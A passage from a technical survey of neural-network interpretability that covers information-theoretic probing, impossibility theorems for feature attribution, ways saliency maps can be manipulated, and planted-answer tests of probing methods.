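The derivation assumes that control labels are independent of the activations, but Hewitt and Liang's labels depend on the word, which the activations partly encode. For a fixed set of activations, this dependence changes only the constant, so it doesn't affect which probe scores best. However, the difference in loss no longer approximates the mutual information.

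In practice, the two criteria agreed much less than Zhu and Rudzicz suggest. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between them was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call these correlations high because the accuracy and loss versions of the same criterion also correlate at only 0.06 to 0.18. But all these values are close to zero, so the two criteria often rank probes differently.

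Zhu and Rudzicz also defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction, arguing that a low loss can come from activations rich in information or from a probe that has learned the task well. The formula for the loss doesn't quite support this. Because KL divergence can't be negative, a low loss requires both, and a probe can't make up for missing information by learning the task better. A more capable probe can extract information that a less capable one would miss, but mutual information doesn't measure how difficult that information is to extract.

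### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how hard it is to extract labels from activations by treating the task as a transmission problem. Alice has the activations and the labels, and she wants to send the labels to Bob, who has only the activations, in as few bits as possible. If both had the same trained probe, Alice could send each label in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

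The online code avoids sending the probe by letting Bob train it himself. Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block contains t₁ labels, each with K possible values, and costs log₂ K bits per label because neither of them has learned anything yet. Both then train the same probe on these labels, starting from the same random weights, and use its probabilities to encode the second block. They retrain on everything sent so far before each further block. If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

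L = t₁·log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

where i runs from 1 to S − 1, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels.

Suppose Alice sends 1,000 yes-or-no labels in three blocks, using the activations of either layer A or layer B:

| Labels in the block | Labels the probe has learned from | Bits per label, layer A | Bits per label, layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
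| 200 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 700 | 300 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Total for 1,000 labels** | | **410 bits** | **490 bits** |

The probe's final loss is 0.3 bits per label on either layer, so the layers would look equal in an ordinary comparison. The 80-bit difference comes entirely from the second block, because after 100 examples a probe on layer A has learned most of the pattern and a probe on layer B has learned little of it.

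Voita and Titov estimate the number of bits needed to transmit the probe by subtracting the fully trained probe's total loss from the total codelength. If the codelength for 1,000 labels is 410 bits with layer A and 490 with layer B, and the loss is 0.3 bits per label for both, the labels take 300 bits, which leaves 110 bits for layer A's probe and 190 for layer B's.

"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" also uses a variational code, in which a sender transmits the probe's weights explicitly. The sender can use less precision, and so fewer bits, for weights whose exact values matter little to the predictions. This code favours small probes, while the paper's online code favours probes that learn from few examples.

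Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo's activations, with the part-of-speech task and the control task of Hewitt and Liang. The table gives the online code in thousands of bits for about 950,000 words:

| Activations | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First context layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
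| Second context layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

The word vectors show the advantage most clearly. The probe is more accurate on the arbitrary tags than on the real ones, because an arbitrary tag depends only on the word and a real tag sometimes depends on the sentence. But the code for the arbitrary tags is longer, since the probe has to memorise them one word at a time. It is 1.75 times as long with the online code and 1.64 times with the variational code, though Voita and Titov describe it as twice as long. The variational code also removes unneeded units from the probe. It kept 33 of the 1,000 units in a hidden layer for the real tags and 214 for the arbitrary ones.

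Code length was also more stable than accuracy. On the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the control task than for the real one in 8 of 10 probe settings, but the control task never had the shorter code. The accuracy ranking of the two context layers changed with the random seed. The first layer scored 97.48% and the second 97.31% with one seed, but 97.38% and 97.48% with another. The first layer had the shorter code with all five seeds.

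Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that had random context layers, and report that the trained layers gave shorter codes, as expected. The one exception in their results is coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), where the variational code was 56,800 bits for ELMo's second layer and 54,300 for the random version. The online code gave the opposite order, 55,000 against 65,000, so the two codes are not always interchangeable.

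A description length is meaningful only in relation to the dataset and procedure that produced it. If Alice sent another 100,000 labels at 0.3 bits each, the totals in the worked example would be 30,410 and 30,490 bits, and the 80-bit difference would be only about a quarter of a percent of the total. Researchers can therefore compare code lengths only when the labels, blocks and probe family are the same.

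### V-information

Instead of charging for a complex reader, a researcher can fix in advance which readers to allow. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, call the allowed set V. V might contain all linear probes, or all networks of a certain size. It must also let readers ignore the activations, so that seeing them can never make the best prediction worse. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average cost any reader f in V can achieve:

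H_V(T|R) = the minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(T|R)

(The minimum may be a limit that readers approach but never reach.) V-information is the saving compared with the best reader in V that sees no activations:

I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

V-information equals mutual information if V, the set of allowed probes, contains every possible probe. If V contains only linear probes, V-information gives "linearly extractable" a precise meaning. Hewitt and colleagues describe the choice of V as a hypothesis about the form in which the network stores the property.

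The simplest case in which the two quantities differ has two independent bits, a and b, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The activations are the pair (a, b), and the label is a XOR b, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Encoding the label takes 1 bit without the activations and 0 bits when an unrestricted probe can use them, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

A linear probe computes a score, w₁·a + w₂·b + k, and converts it into a probability. The scores for the two inputs labelled 0, (0, 0) and (1, 1), add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2k, and so do the scores for the two labelled 1. The average score is therefore the same for both labels, so more confident predictions on some inputs increase the loss on others. The probe does best by answering ½ every time, which gives a loss of 1 bit, so the linear V-information is zero.

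This holds even though a linear classifier can get three of the four inputs right. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 90% on three inputs, the constraint on the scores makes that probability 1 in 730 on the fourth. The log loss on the fourth input is then 9.5 bits, and the average over all four is 2.5 bits, which is worse than guessing. An accuracy of 75% is compatible with zero V-information because accuracy doesn't depend on how much probability the probe gives to its wrong answers.

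If the next layer computes a XOR b, using the same two max(0, z) units as the MLP probe on the toy network, a linear probe can predict the label with a loss as close to zero as desired. The linear V-information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

V-information can rise from one layer to the next, although mutual information can't. The proof of the data-processing inequality relies on a probe of the earlier layer that performs the network's computation and then reads the result. Such a probe is always available if probes are unrestricted, but not if V contains only linear probes, which can't compute functions such as XOR. The network's computation can therefore increase the information usable by a linear probe. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption, which gives a codebreaker with unlimited computing power no new information but makes a message readable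 to everyone else. This is also consistent with Alain and Bengio's finding that linear probes do better on deeper layers.

In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained nearly linear probes to predict the correct answer to logic puzzles and mathematics problems from a language model's activations. Their technique, which they call V-probing, is unrelated to V-information. In models trained to reason, the probes became more accurate as the model wrote out its reasoning. On a factual task that needed little reasoning, accuracy stayed fairly constant. Extra computation without meaningful text was not enough to produce the improvement. The question already determines the answer, so writing out the reasoning can't add mutual information about the answer, but it makes the answer easier to extract.

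V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate from a sample is probably close to the true value if V isn't too rich and no reader assigns extreme probabilities. For linear readers that predict a number, with data and weights of bounded magnitude, the error bound shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many examples halve it.

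*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses pointwise V-information, which applies the same idea to single examples by measuring how many bits the input saves in encoding the label. The value can be negative for a single example, although the average over the whole distribution can't be. If a label has probability ½ without the input and ¼ with it, the value is 1 − 2 = −1 bit.

### Conditional probing

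Researchers often compare a layer with a baseline, such as word vectors, by subtracting the baseline's score from the layer's. The difference can miss information that only the layer contains. Suppose the label consists of two independent fair bits, the baseline reveals the first, and the layer reveals the second. Both score 1 bit, so the difference is zero even though only the layer reveals the second bit.

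Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe reads the baseline B together with the layer R, and the other reads B together with zeros. The difference in loss estimates the conditional V-information:

I_V(R→T | B) = H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|B,R)

In the example, the first probe can predict both bits and the second can predict only one, so the result is 1 bit. With unlimited probes, conditioning on the word would not change Pimentel and colleagues' gain, because R already contains the word. With limited probes, it can change the gain, because R may contain the word in a form that the probe can't decode.

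Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes to compare ELMo's two context layers, with its word vectors as the baseline. These are their results in bits:

| Property | Layer 1, baseline subtracted | Layer 2, baseline subtracted | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

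For part of speech, conditioning halved the gap between the layers. Much of the apparent loss in the second layer was information that the word vectors already supplied, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. In RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, linearly extractable information about part of speech also seemed to fade in the later layers, but the information that the word vectors lack lasted much longer. Conditioning didn't change the pattern for sentiment or for names of people and places.

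*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also defines a conditional form, which measures the usable information one representation adds to another. In each case the result depends on V. For example, with a as the baseline and b as the layer, a linear probe would find no conditional information about a XOR b, even though a and b together determine it.

### Readers with limited data

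V-information describes the best reader in V, however many examples it would take to find that reader. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, instead measure what a reader can extract after a given amount of training. Their reader starts with prior beliefs and updates them on a dataset d of N labelled examples. Its Bayesian mutual information is

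I(R→T | d) = cost without the activations − cost with the activations

Both terms are the reader's average cost per label on the true distribution, using the beliefs it has formed from d.

Bayesian mutual information can be negative, because a reader's prior can be misleading. Pimentel and Cotterell describe two unrelated variables and a reader whose prior favours a match between them. If each variable has two equally likely values, the reader gives a match a probability of ⅔ before seeing any data. When it predicts one variable from the other, its surprisal is 0.58 bits if they match and 1.58 bits if they don't, an average of 1.08 bits. Its surprisal would be 1 bit if it ignored the second variable, so the Bayesian mutual information is about −0.08 bits.

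When trained on few examples, real probes also predicted grammatical relations in English worse with the activations of BERT and its relatives than without them, because the probes overfitted to the many dimensions. FastText vectors improved predictions even with so few examples.

With more data, Bayesian mutual information approaches mutual information if the reader's possible beliefs include the true relationship, and V-information if they don't. Pimentel and Cotterell therefore look at how quickly it rises. In the example with 1,000 labels, suppose both labels are equally common, so that encoding each one by guessing takes about 1 bit. Suppose also that Bayesian mutual information reaches 0.7 bits with either layer after 300 examples, but after 100 it is 0.5 bits with layer A and 0.1 with layer B. Description length adds up the bits needed to encode the labels along this learning curve,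 while Bayesian mutual information gives the curve's height at one point. Unlike the total, the height doesn't grow without limit as the dataset grows.

### The missing output

All these quantities depend on a property, some activations and a set of probes, but not on the network's output. In the toy network, with independent fair inputs, h1 and h2 each have 1 bit of mutual information and 1 bit of linear V-information with the input they copy, and their labels can be sent with equally short codes. But only h1 affects the output. Information-theoretic probing allows more exact claims about whether a property is encoded or extractable, but these claims aren't evidence that the network uses the property. Saliency has the opposite limitation, since the gradient ∂F/∂h involves the output F but no property.

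A researcher could choose the output y itself as the property. If the inputs were independent, h1 would then have 1 bit of information about y and h2 would have none, which is correct. But if x1 and x2 were always equal in the data, both units would have 1 bit, and the measure would again fail to distinguish the unit that determines the output from the one that is only correlated with it.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, choose V to bring the measure closer to the information the network uses. They argue that the probe should have exactly the same form as the component that reads the activations. The result estimates how much information that component could extract, which is an upper bound on how much it does extract.

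Pimentel and colleagues tested this on attention heads, the only parts of these language models that combine information from different words. A head multiplies the activations of each pair of words by two learned matrices to get a score, which determines how much weight one word gives the other. The probe does the same with new matrices of the same size. They trained it to make its weights follow the sentence's grammatical tree. The probability of a tree is the product of the weights along its links, divided by the sum of these products over all possible trees.

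English sentences contain an estimated 31.2 bits of information about their syntax trees on average. The probe extracted 28.0 bits, or 90%, from the best layer of BERT. It extracted 27.7 bits from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, but far less from an untrained network of the same design. A probe that had to use the same matrix twice, as in some earlier work on syntax, recovered only 23 bits, so those earlier probes had underestimated how much information an attention head could extract.

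Pimentel and colleagues then put the weights from BERT's own attention heads into the same formula. None of the heads produced weights that closely resembled grammatical trees. Different heads may each follow some of the links, or BERT may use syntax in a way that doesn't show up as a tree. The experiment doesn't show whether BERT uses the 28 bits.

The architectural bottleneck restricts the probe to the form of the network's next step but lets the researcher choose new weights, so the probe can extract information that the network doesn't use. In the toy network, the output depends on a unit of the form max(0, w₁·h1 + w₂·h2 + k). A unit of this form can extract x2 perfectly, for example with w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1 and k = 0, but in the trained network w₂ is 0, so the unit ignores h2. A gradient is computed with the trained weights, so it correctly gives h2 a score of zero.

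### Scoring highlights by description length

Description length can also measure how informative an attribution is about a network's behaviour. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026) gave language models a question and a passage that contradicted what the model had learned in training. One passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. A model may answer "Ankara" from the passage or "Newport" from memory. A reader should be able to tell from useful highlights which source the model relied on.

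To test this, Sun and colleagues took the five highest attribution scores among the words of the passage. They trained a probe to predict from these five numbers whether the model had answered from the passage or from memory. The score is the length of the online code, sent one label at a time and averaged over the N examples:

bits per example = −(1/N) · Σₜ log₂ p(label t | its five scores, using a probe trained on the earlier examples)

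A shorter code means the attributions make the model's choice easier to predict. Here the label describes the network's own behaviour, so the measure involves the output. Sun and colleagues also calculated mutual information, but warn that it overfits easily because it doesn't penalise complexity.

The comparison covered four methods, five models and four datasets. Feature ablation, which replaces one word at a time and records the change in the answer's score, removed about 19.8% of the uncertainty about the source in half the combinations. Integrated gradients and attention weights removed about 9%. All the methods did better when the passage was unrelated to the question.

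The result for integrated gradients is evidence that its five largest scores carry little information about the source, but it doesn't show that the method fails in general. Sun and colleagues used only ten steps along the path from the baseline, fewer than the method usually needs, so the approximation may explain part of the poor result. The probe also receives only the sizes of the scores, not the words they belong to. A map that correctly highlighted "Ankara" could still do badly if its largest scores were about the same size whichever source the model used.

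A short code can also result from something other than a good explanation. The fourth method, MechLight, which uses the attention weights of a single head, removed about 16.5% of the uncertainty. MechLight picks the head that most favours the passage's answer when the model answers from the passage, and the head that most favours the remembered answer when the model answers from memory, so the choice of head already depends on the label. If the two kinds of head typically have different attention patterns, the probe could use those patterns to predict the label, even if the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's choice.

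## What theorems rule out for attribution

In tests by Sun and colleagues, integrated gradients revealed little about the source of a model's answer, but a coarse approximation may have been the cause. Theorems avoid this problem because they apply to attributions computed exactly. The best-known theorem is in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, preprint 2022, journal version 2024). It shows that models that behave in opposite ways near an input can receive identical attributions there, so no rule for interpreting those attributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

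### One score, three slopes

A single feature z is enough to show how this happens. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1, and three functions:

f(z) = z

g(z) = 3z up to z = 0.5, then 2 − z

k(z) = 2z up to z = 0.5, then 1

The function k is the output of the toy network as h1 varies. All three functions rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Each function has only one feature, so by completeness its integrated gradient equals the whole change, which is 1. For g, the average slope is ½·3 + ½·(−1) = 1.

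| Function | Integrated gradient | Slope at the input | Output when z falls to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| g | 1 | −1 | 1.1 |
| k | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who takes a positive score to mean that a small decrease in z would lower the output is right about f but wrong about g and k. The score is correct in all three cases, because moving z from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, but it doesn't measure how the output changes near z = 1.

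### Why no test beats guessing

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues allow the baseline to be a distribution of inputs, in which case completeness requires the scores to add up to F(x) minus the average output over that distribution. The proof needs linearity only for models that add up a separate function of each feature, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …. Each feature must get the score that its own function would get alone. Both conditions hold for integrated gradients and for SHAP, a widely used method that averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added.

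The more common definition of linearity, that the attribution of a sum of functions is the sum of their attributions, is too weak on its own. With two features, a method could give the first feature its gradient as a score and the second whatever score makes the total correct. This method would be complete and linear in the common sense, but its first score would reveal the slope exactly. It is excluded if features that don't affect the model's output must score zero.

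Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the output increases with a feature near the input. Let M₁ be the set of models for which it does and M₀ the set for which it does not. A test h turns the attributions φ into a probability of answering "yes". Its quality depends on two numbers, each taken over the worst model in the set:

specificity = the minimum over models in M₀ of 1 − h(φ)

sensitivity = the minimum over models in M₁ of h(φ)

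The test could ignore the attributions and answer "yes" with probability p every time. Its specificity would then be 1 − p and its sensitivity p, which add up to 1. The theorem states that no test based only on a complete and linear attribution can do better:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The proof needs only two models with the same attributions, one from each set, such as g from M₀ and f from M₁. The test receives the same scores for both, so it returns "yes" with the same probability, q. Specificity is then at most 1 − q and sensitivity at most q. These bounds still hold with extra features, because if both models add the same function of those features, linearity gives the features the same scores in both.

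Such pairs depend on two assumptions. First, the class of models must be rich enough to combine the local behaviours in question with suitable values farther away. Neural networks can do this easily, since two max(0, z) units can produce g on this interval as 3·max(0, z) − 4·max(0, z − 0.5). Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question. With a baseline of 0.6, f would score 0.4 and g would score −0.4, and the signs would correctly show which function rises between 0.6 and 1.

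### What the theorem leaves intact

A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so dividing a feature's integrated gradient by the change in that feature gives the slope. A researcher who knows that the model is linear can therefore rule out both g and k from a score of 1.

A limit on curvature can also be enough. If the slope of a smooth function changes at a rate of at most C, then a total change of 1 between z = 0 and z = 1 implies a slope of at least 1 − C/2 at the input, which is positive for any C below 2. Taimeskhanov and Garreau similarly show that complete attributions approach gradient × (input − baseline) as curvature decreases. They fairly see the impossibility theorem as a consequence of very general assumptions about the model, but a researcher who relies on narrower assumptions has to check them, and networks built from max(0, z) units have kinks, where the slope changes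 abruptly.

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient works for questions about infinitesimal changes, such as whether an arbitrarily small increase in z raises the output. It correctly gives 1, −1 and 0 for the three functions. But it predicts the effects of large changes poorly. For g, it predicts that moving z from 1 to 0 will raise the output by 1, but the output falls by 1.

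The gradient's success also doesn't extend to a neighbourhood of fixed size. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) compares all the functions that fit a model's prediction at one point with those that also fit its explanation there. The paper calls the explanation informative if the second set is less complex, as measured by how well its members can fit random labels. Among all differentiable functions, the gradient is not informative, because it excludes functions with a different slope at that point but the rest can still do almost anything elsewhere. It becomes informative when gradients and curvature are known to be low. SHAP has a similar limitation on decision trees, unless the trees are shallow.

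A researcher can instead query the model directly, for example by evaluating it at many points near an input to find out whether the output rises there. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that, once the question is clearly defined, this simple approach can outperform many complex attribution methods. However, queries can miss behaviour that occurs in only a small part of the neighbourhood. If 1% of nearby points show it, 500 random queries will all miss it with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If only one point in a million shows it, 500 queries will almost certainly miss it.

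### From worst cases to trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on networks trained on real data, because a worst-case theorem doesn't show how often trained networks behave like g. They tested whether attributions could answer practical questions, such as whether changing a feature would improve a person's outcome. To score each method, they varied the threshold for answering "yes" and plotted sensitivity against the false alarm rate (a ROC curve). Integrated gradients and SHAP often came close to the diagonal line that guessing produces, so the problem is not confined to functions built for a proof. These results cover particular questions and datasets, though, and the theorem doesn't imply that attributions will fail on every network.

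### When the features are internal activations

The proof also applies to features other than pixels. Integrated gradients is still complete and linear when applied to a layer's activations, with the layers above as the model, and so is conductance. Bilodeau and colleagues extend their theorem to groups of features, so scoring a group of units together doesn't avoid the problem either.

The theorem also applies to a hidden layer if the layers above it could implement functions like f and g. It doesn't apply to the last hidden layer when the output is a raw class score, because that score is a weighted sum of the layer's activations. In that case, multiplying the gradient by any change in the activations gives the exact change in the class score. Lower in the network, the layers above are usually nonlinear, and slightly increasing the activation of a unit with an attribution score of 1 might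 raise, lower or not change the output.

Ablation has the same limitation. Setting z to 0 lowers the output by 1 for f, g and k alike, so even a real intervention doesn't show what a smaller one would do. How an intervention's effect depends on its size is a separate question from whether the network uses the component at all.

If a feature's integrated gradient is computed exactly and is nonzero, the slope with respect to that feature must be nonzero somewhere along the path, so the output depends on the feature there. A score of zero doesn't show that the output is independent of the feature, because positive and negative slopes can cancel. For example, a function of one feature that rises from 0 to 1 along the path and returns to 0 at the input gives that feature a score of zero, even though the output depends on it.

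### Logit gradients that change while the probabilities do not

The plain gradient gives the exact slope of the chosen output, but the choice of output can make that slope meaningless. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider a classifier's logits, the raw class scores that softmax turns into probabilities. They add the same function s(x) of the input to every logit:

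new logitᵢ(x) = logitᵢ(x) + s(x)

Adding the same function s(x) to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged for every input x, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. But it changes the gradient of each logit by the gradient of s, which can be any vector at a given input.

Suppose the logit for "cat" is 2·x1 and the logit for "dog" is 0. The softmax probabilities depend only on x1. Adding 10·x2 to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the gradient of the "cat" logit is now 2 for x1 and 10 for x2. A saliency map of that logit would rank x2 above x1, although x2 has no effect on the classification.

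The same thing can happen inside a network. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows this with VGG19, an image classifier. After the alteration, heat maps for the last convolutional layer highlighted the upper left corner when computed from the logits, whatever class the network assigned to the image. Those computed from the probabilities did not change.

Someone altered that network deliberately, but ordinary training doesn't prevent a function like s from arising, because the usual classification loss is the same with or without it. Taking the gradient of the difference between two logits removes s exactly and avoids the saturation that affects the gradient of a probability near 1.

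Logit gradients often highlight the object in an ordinary network, even though they can be arbitrary. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that each logit also measures how typical an image is of its class. The gradient would then show which changes make the image more typical, and not necessarily which features distinguish the class from others. To test this, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra objective that brought this implicit measure closer to the real distribution of images. The gradient maps improved, although accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. An objective with the opposite effect made the maps worse. These results support a link between the quality of the maps and how closely the measure matches the real distribution, but the claim that ordinary training produces this match by accident remains a conjecture.

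### Changing the map by changing the image

In Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, the network stays fixed and the image changes. They choose a target map t, such as the saliency map of a cat, and search for a slightly altered photograph x̃ of a dog that minimises

‖map(x̃) − t‖² + γ·‖output(x̃) − output(x)‖²

The first term pulls the map toward the target, the second keeps the output close to its original value, and γ sets the balance between them. The search follows the gradient of this sum for a few thousand steps. This requires the map's derivative, which is zero almost everywhere in a network of max(0, z) units. The search therefore uses a smooth approximation of the network, and the result is then tested on the original.

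Researchers altered 100 images to make their attribution maps match chosen target maps. They did this for each of six attribution methods, including the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. On VGG-16, the maps closely resembled their targets, even though the altered images looked almost identical to the originals and the predicted class never changed. The class outputs typically moved by about 0.001.

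Integrated gradients satisfies completeness before and after the change. Because the output and baseline barely change, the scores add up to nearly the same total, but they are distributed completely differently over the pixels. The gradient maps are also accurate, since each one gives the network's actual slopes at that exact image. The experiment refutes the assumption that those slopes are typical of very similar images.

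Dombrowski and colleagues trace this to curvature. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface of inputs that share the same output, so where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way. They prove that the change in the gradient's direction is at most the surface's largest curvature times the distance travelled along it. Replacing max(0, z) with the smooth function

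(1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz))

reduces the bound, which is proportional to β. With β around 1, they could largely recover the original maps from the manipulated images, and SmoothGrad gave similar protection at a higher cost. The smoothed map, however, gives the slopes of a smoothed network and not those of the network in use.

An adversary who controls training can instead alter the model. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses the fact that real data may occupy only a thin surface within the space of possible inputs. The model's outputs on that surface don't determine its slopes in directions that leave the surface. If x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, the functions x1, x2 and 10·x1 − 9·x2 give the same output for every real example, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, −9). These gradients correctly distinguish three functions that would respond differently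 if someone changed x1 alone, and are misleading only as a description of how the models behave on real data.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Correlated features are also the subject of Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers. They prove that no ranking of features can have all of these properties:

- It is faithful if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's attribution for j is larger.
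- It is stable if it is the same for every model in the class.
- It is complete if it ranks every pair of features. (This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to a change in output.)

The proof assumes that for some pair of features j and k, one model gives j the larger attribution and another gives k the larger one. A faithful ranking must place j above k for the first model and k above j for the second, so it can't be the same for both. A ranking that leaves the pair unordered isn't complete.

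The argument is valid but concerns many models. For one fixed network with no tied scores, sorting the features by attribution gives a faithful and complete ranking, and stability imposes no further condition. The theorem therefore doesn't limit what attribution can establish about that network, but it does limit claims such as "models trained on these data rely mainly on income", because retraining with a different random seed might put a correlated feature first. Caraker and colleagues report unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets.

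Correlation alone doesn't guarantee such reversals. Caraker and colleagues state that reversals must occur for any data with positively correlated features if the training algorithm treats the features symmetrically, but their proof also needs the features to be interchangeable in the data. For example, if the correct output is x1 and x2 is a noisy copy of x1, models trained on enough data should consistently rank x1 first. For neural networks, Caraker and colleagues claim the result only when training makes one feature in each correlated group dominant.

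Their estimates of how uneven the attributions become rest on the stronger assumption that a feature's attribution is proportional to how much the model uses it. For gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, they predict that at a correlation of 0.95 the dominant feature will be used 10.26 times as often as another in its group. They measured a ratio of 2.16 with trees that make only one split and 1.32 with trees of depth 3. They add a correction for this and describe the formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions. The proof checker Lean verified 305 of their theorems and lemmas, which shows that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold for real models.

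The preprint also wrongly claims that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Integrated gradients has both properties, and the earlier theorem limits what methods with these properties can reveal.

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues average the attributions of 25 or more separately trained models and report features as tied when the average can't separate them. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so its ranking can differ from that of the model in use. Applying the method to internal components would also require matching them across networks, because unit 12 in one trained network may not correspond to unit 12 in another.

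## Tests with a planted answer

The theorems show that attributions can mislead, but not how often a method is right about a trained network. To measure that, a researcher has to know the right answer, which nobody knows for most networks. People often judge saliency maps by eye instead. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that this invites confirmation bias, because viewers who see an object highlighted conclude that the network uses that object, even if it relies on something else.

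In a planted-answer test, researchers build the data or the network so that they know which property the network needs. They then apply the method and count misses, where something the network needs gets a low score, and false alarms, where something it doesn't need gets a high score. The toy network is a small test of this kind, because its formula shows that h2 is unused. Researchers don't write a trained network's formula by hand, so they usually plant the answer in the training data by making a property either useless or indispensable.

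### Probing for a property the network doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) made three grammatical properties useless for the task their networks learned. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and the data came from a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs. To make tense useless, they kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. If every sentence has the same tense, knowing the tense can't help a network choose between the three answers. They built two more sets the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

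For comparison, they trained other networks on random samples of the same size, in which the property varied. They then froze all the networks and trained an MLP probe to predict the property from each network's sentence vectors, a task on which guessing would score 50%. The words that carried the property in the test sentences did not carry it in the training sentences, so memorising words would not help the probe.

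| Network | Property | Probe accuracy if the property varied in training | Probe accuracy if it was constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | Tense | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Sum of word vectors | Subject number | 76.6% | 75.7% |
| Sum of word vectors | Object number | 75.5% | 74.4% |
| BiLSTM | Tense | 80.4% | 78.4% |
| BiLSTM | Subject number | 81.5% | 78.9% |
| BiLSTM | Object number | 72.7% | 72.8% |

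A BiLSTM reads the sentence one word at a time in both directions, and this one uses its final state as the sentence vector. Across four network designs and three properties, making the property useless never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points. A researcher who saw only the 82.2% might have concluded that the network relies on tense to make its inferences.

Much of the information came from word vectors that other researchers had trained on a separate task. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probes' accuracy on tense fell to 61–63% for the networks trained only on past-tense sentences and was about the same for the comparison networks.

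The planted answer is not fully certain. The rule that sorted sentences by tense agreed with existing labels only 89.4% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the training data. Even if every training sentence had the same tense, that would not determine how a network responds to a present-tense sentence. The experiment shows that the networks did not need tense, but not that changing the tense would leave their output unchanged.

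A second experiment comes closer to showing that. Ravichander and colleagues replaced the sentences with strings of letters, each beginning with *a* or *b*. One string counts as implying another if both begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* at a random later position in half of the strings, regardless of the correct answer. A BiLSTM reached 100% accuracy on held-out strings. Because the correct answer never depends on *c*, the presence of *c* can't be changing the decisions of a network that is always right on such strings. A probe still detected *c* with 90.3% accuracy, compared with 50.2% for always giving the more common answer.

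In another version of the data, *c* appeared in exactly those strings that began with *a*, so the network could have used *c* in place of the initial *a*. The probe's accuracy was 91.1%, less than one point higher than when *c* was noise.

An untrained BiLSTM might also retain *c*, so the 90.3% is not evidence that the network learned to track it. But the result does show that a probe can have high accuracy for a property that doesn't affect the network's decisions.

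Ravichander and colleagues also tried to remove *c* by training the network against a second classifier, which was trained to detect it. That classifier ended up at 48% accuracy, no better than guessing, but a new probe trained afterwards still detected *c* 95.3% of the time, so the classifier's failure was not evidence that the information was gone. Networks with fewer hidden units retained less of *c* while solving the task equally well. If spare capacity is the reason, language models with thousands of activations per layer should retain a lot of information they don't need.

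### When the label and the dataset coincide

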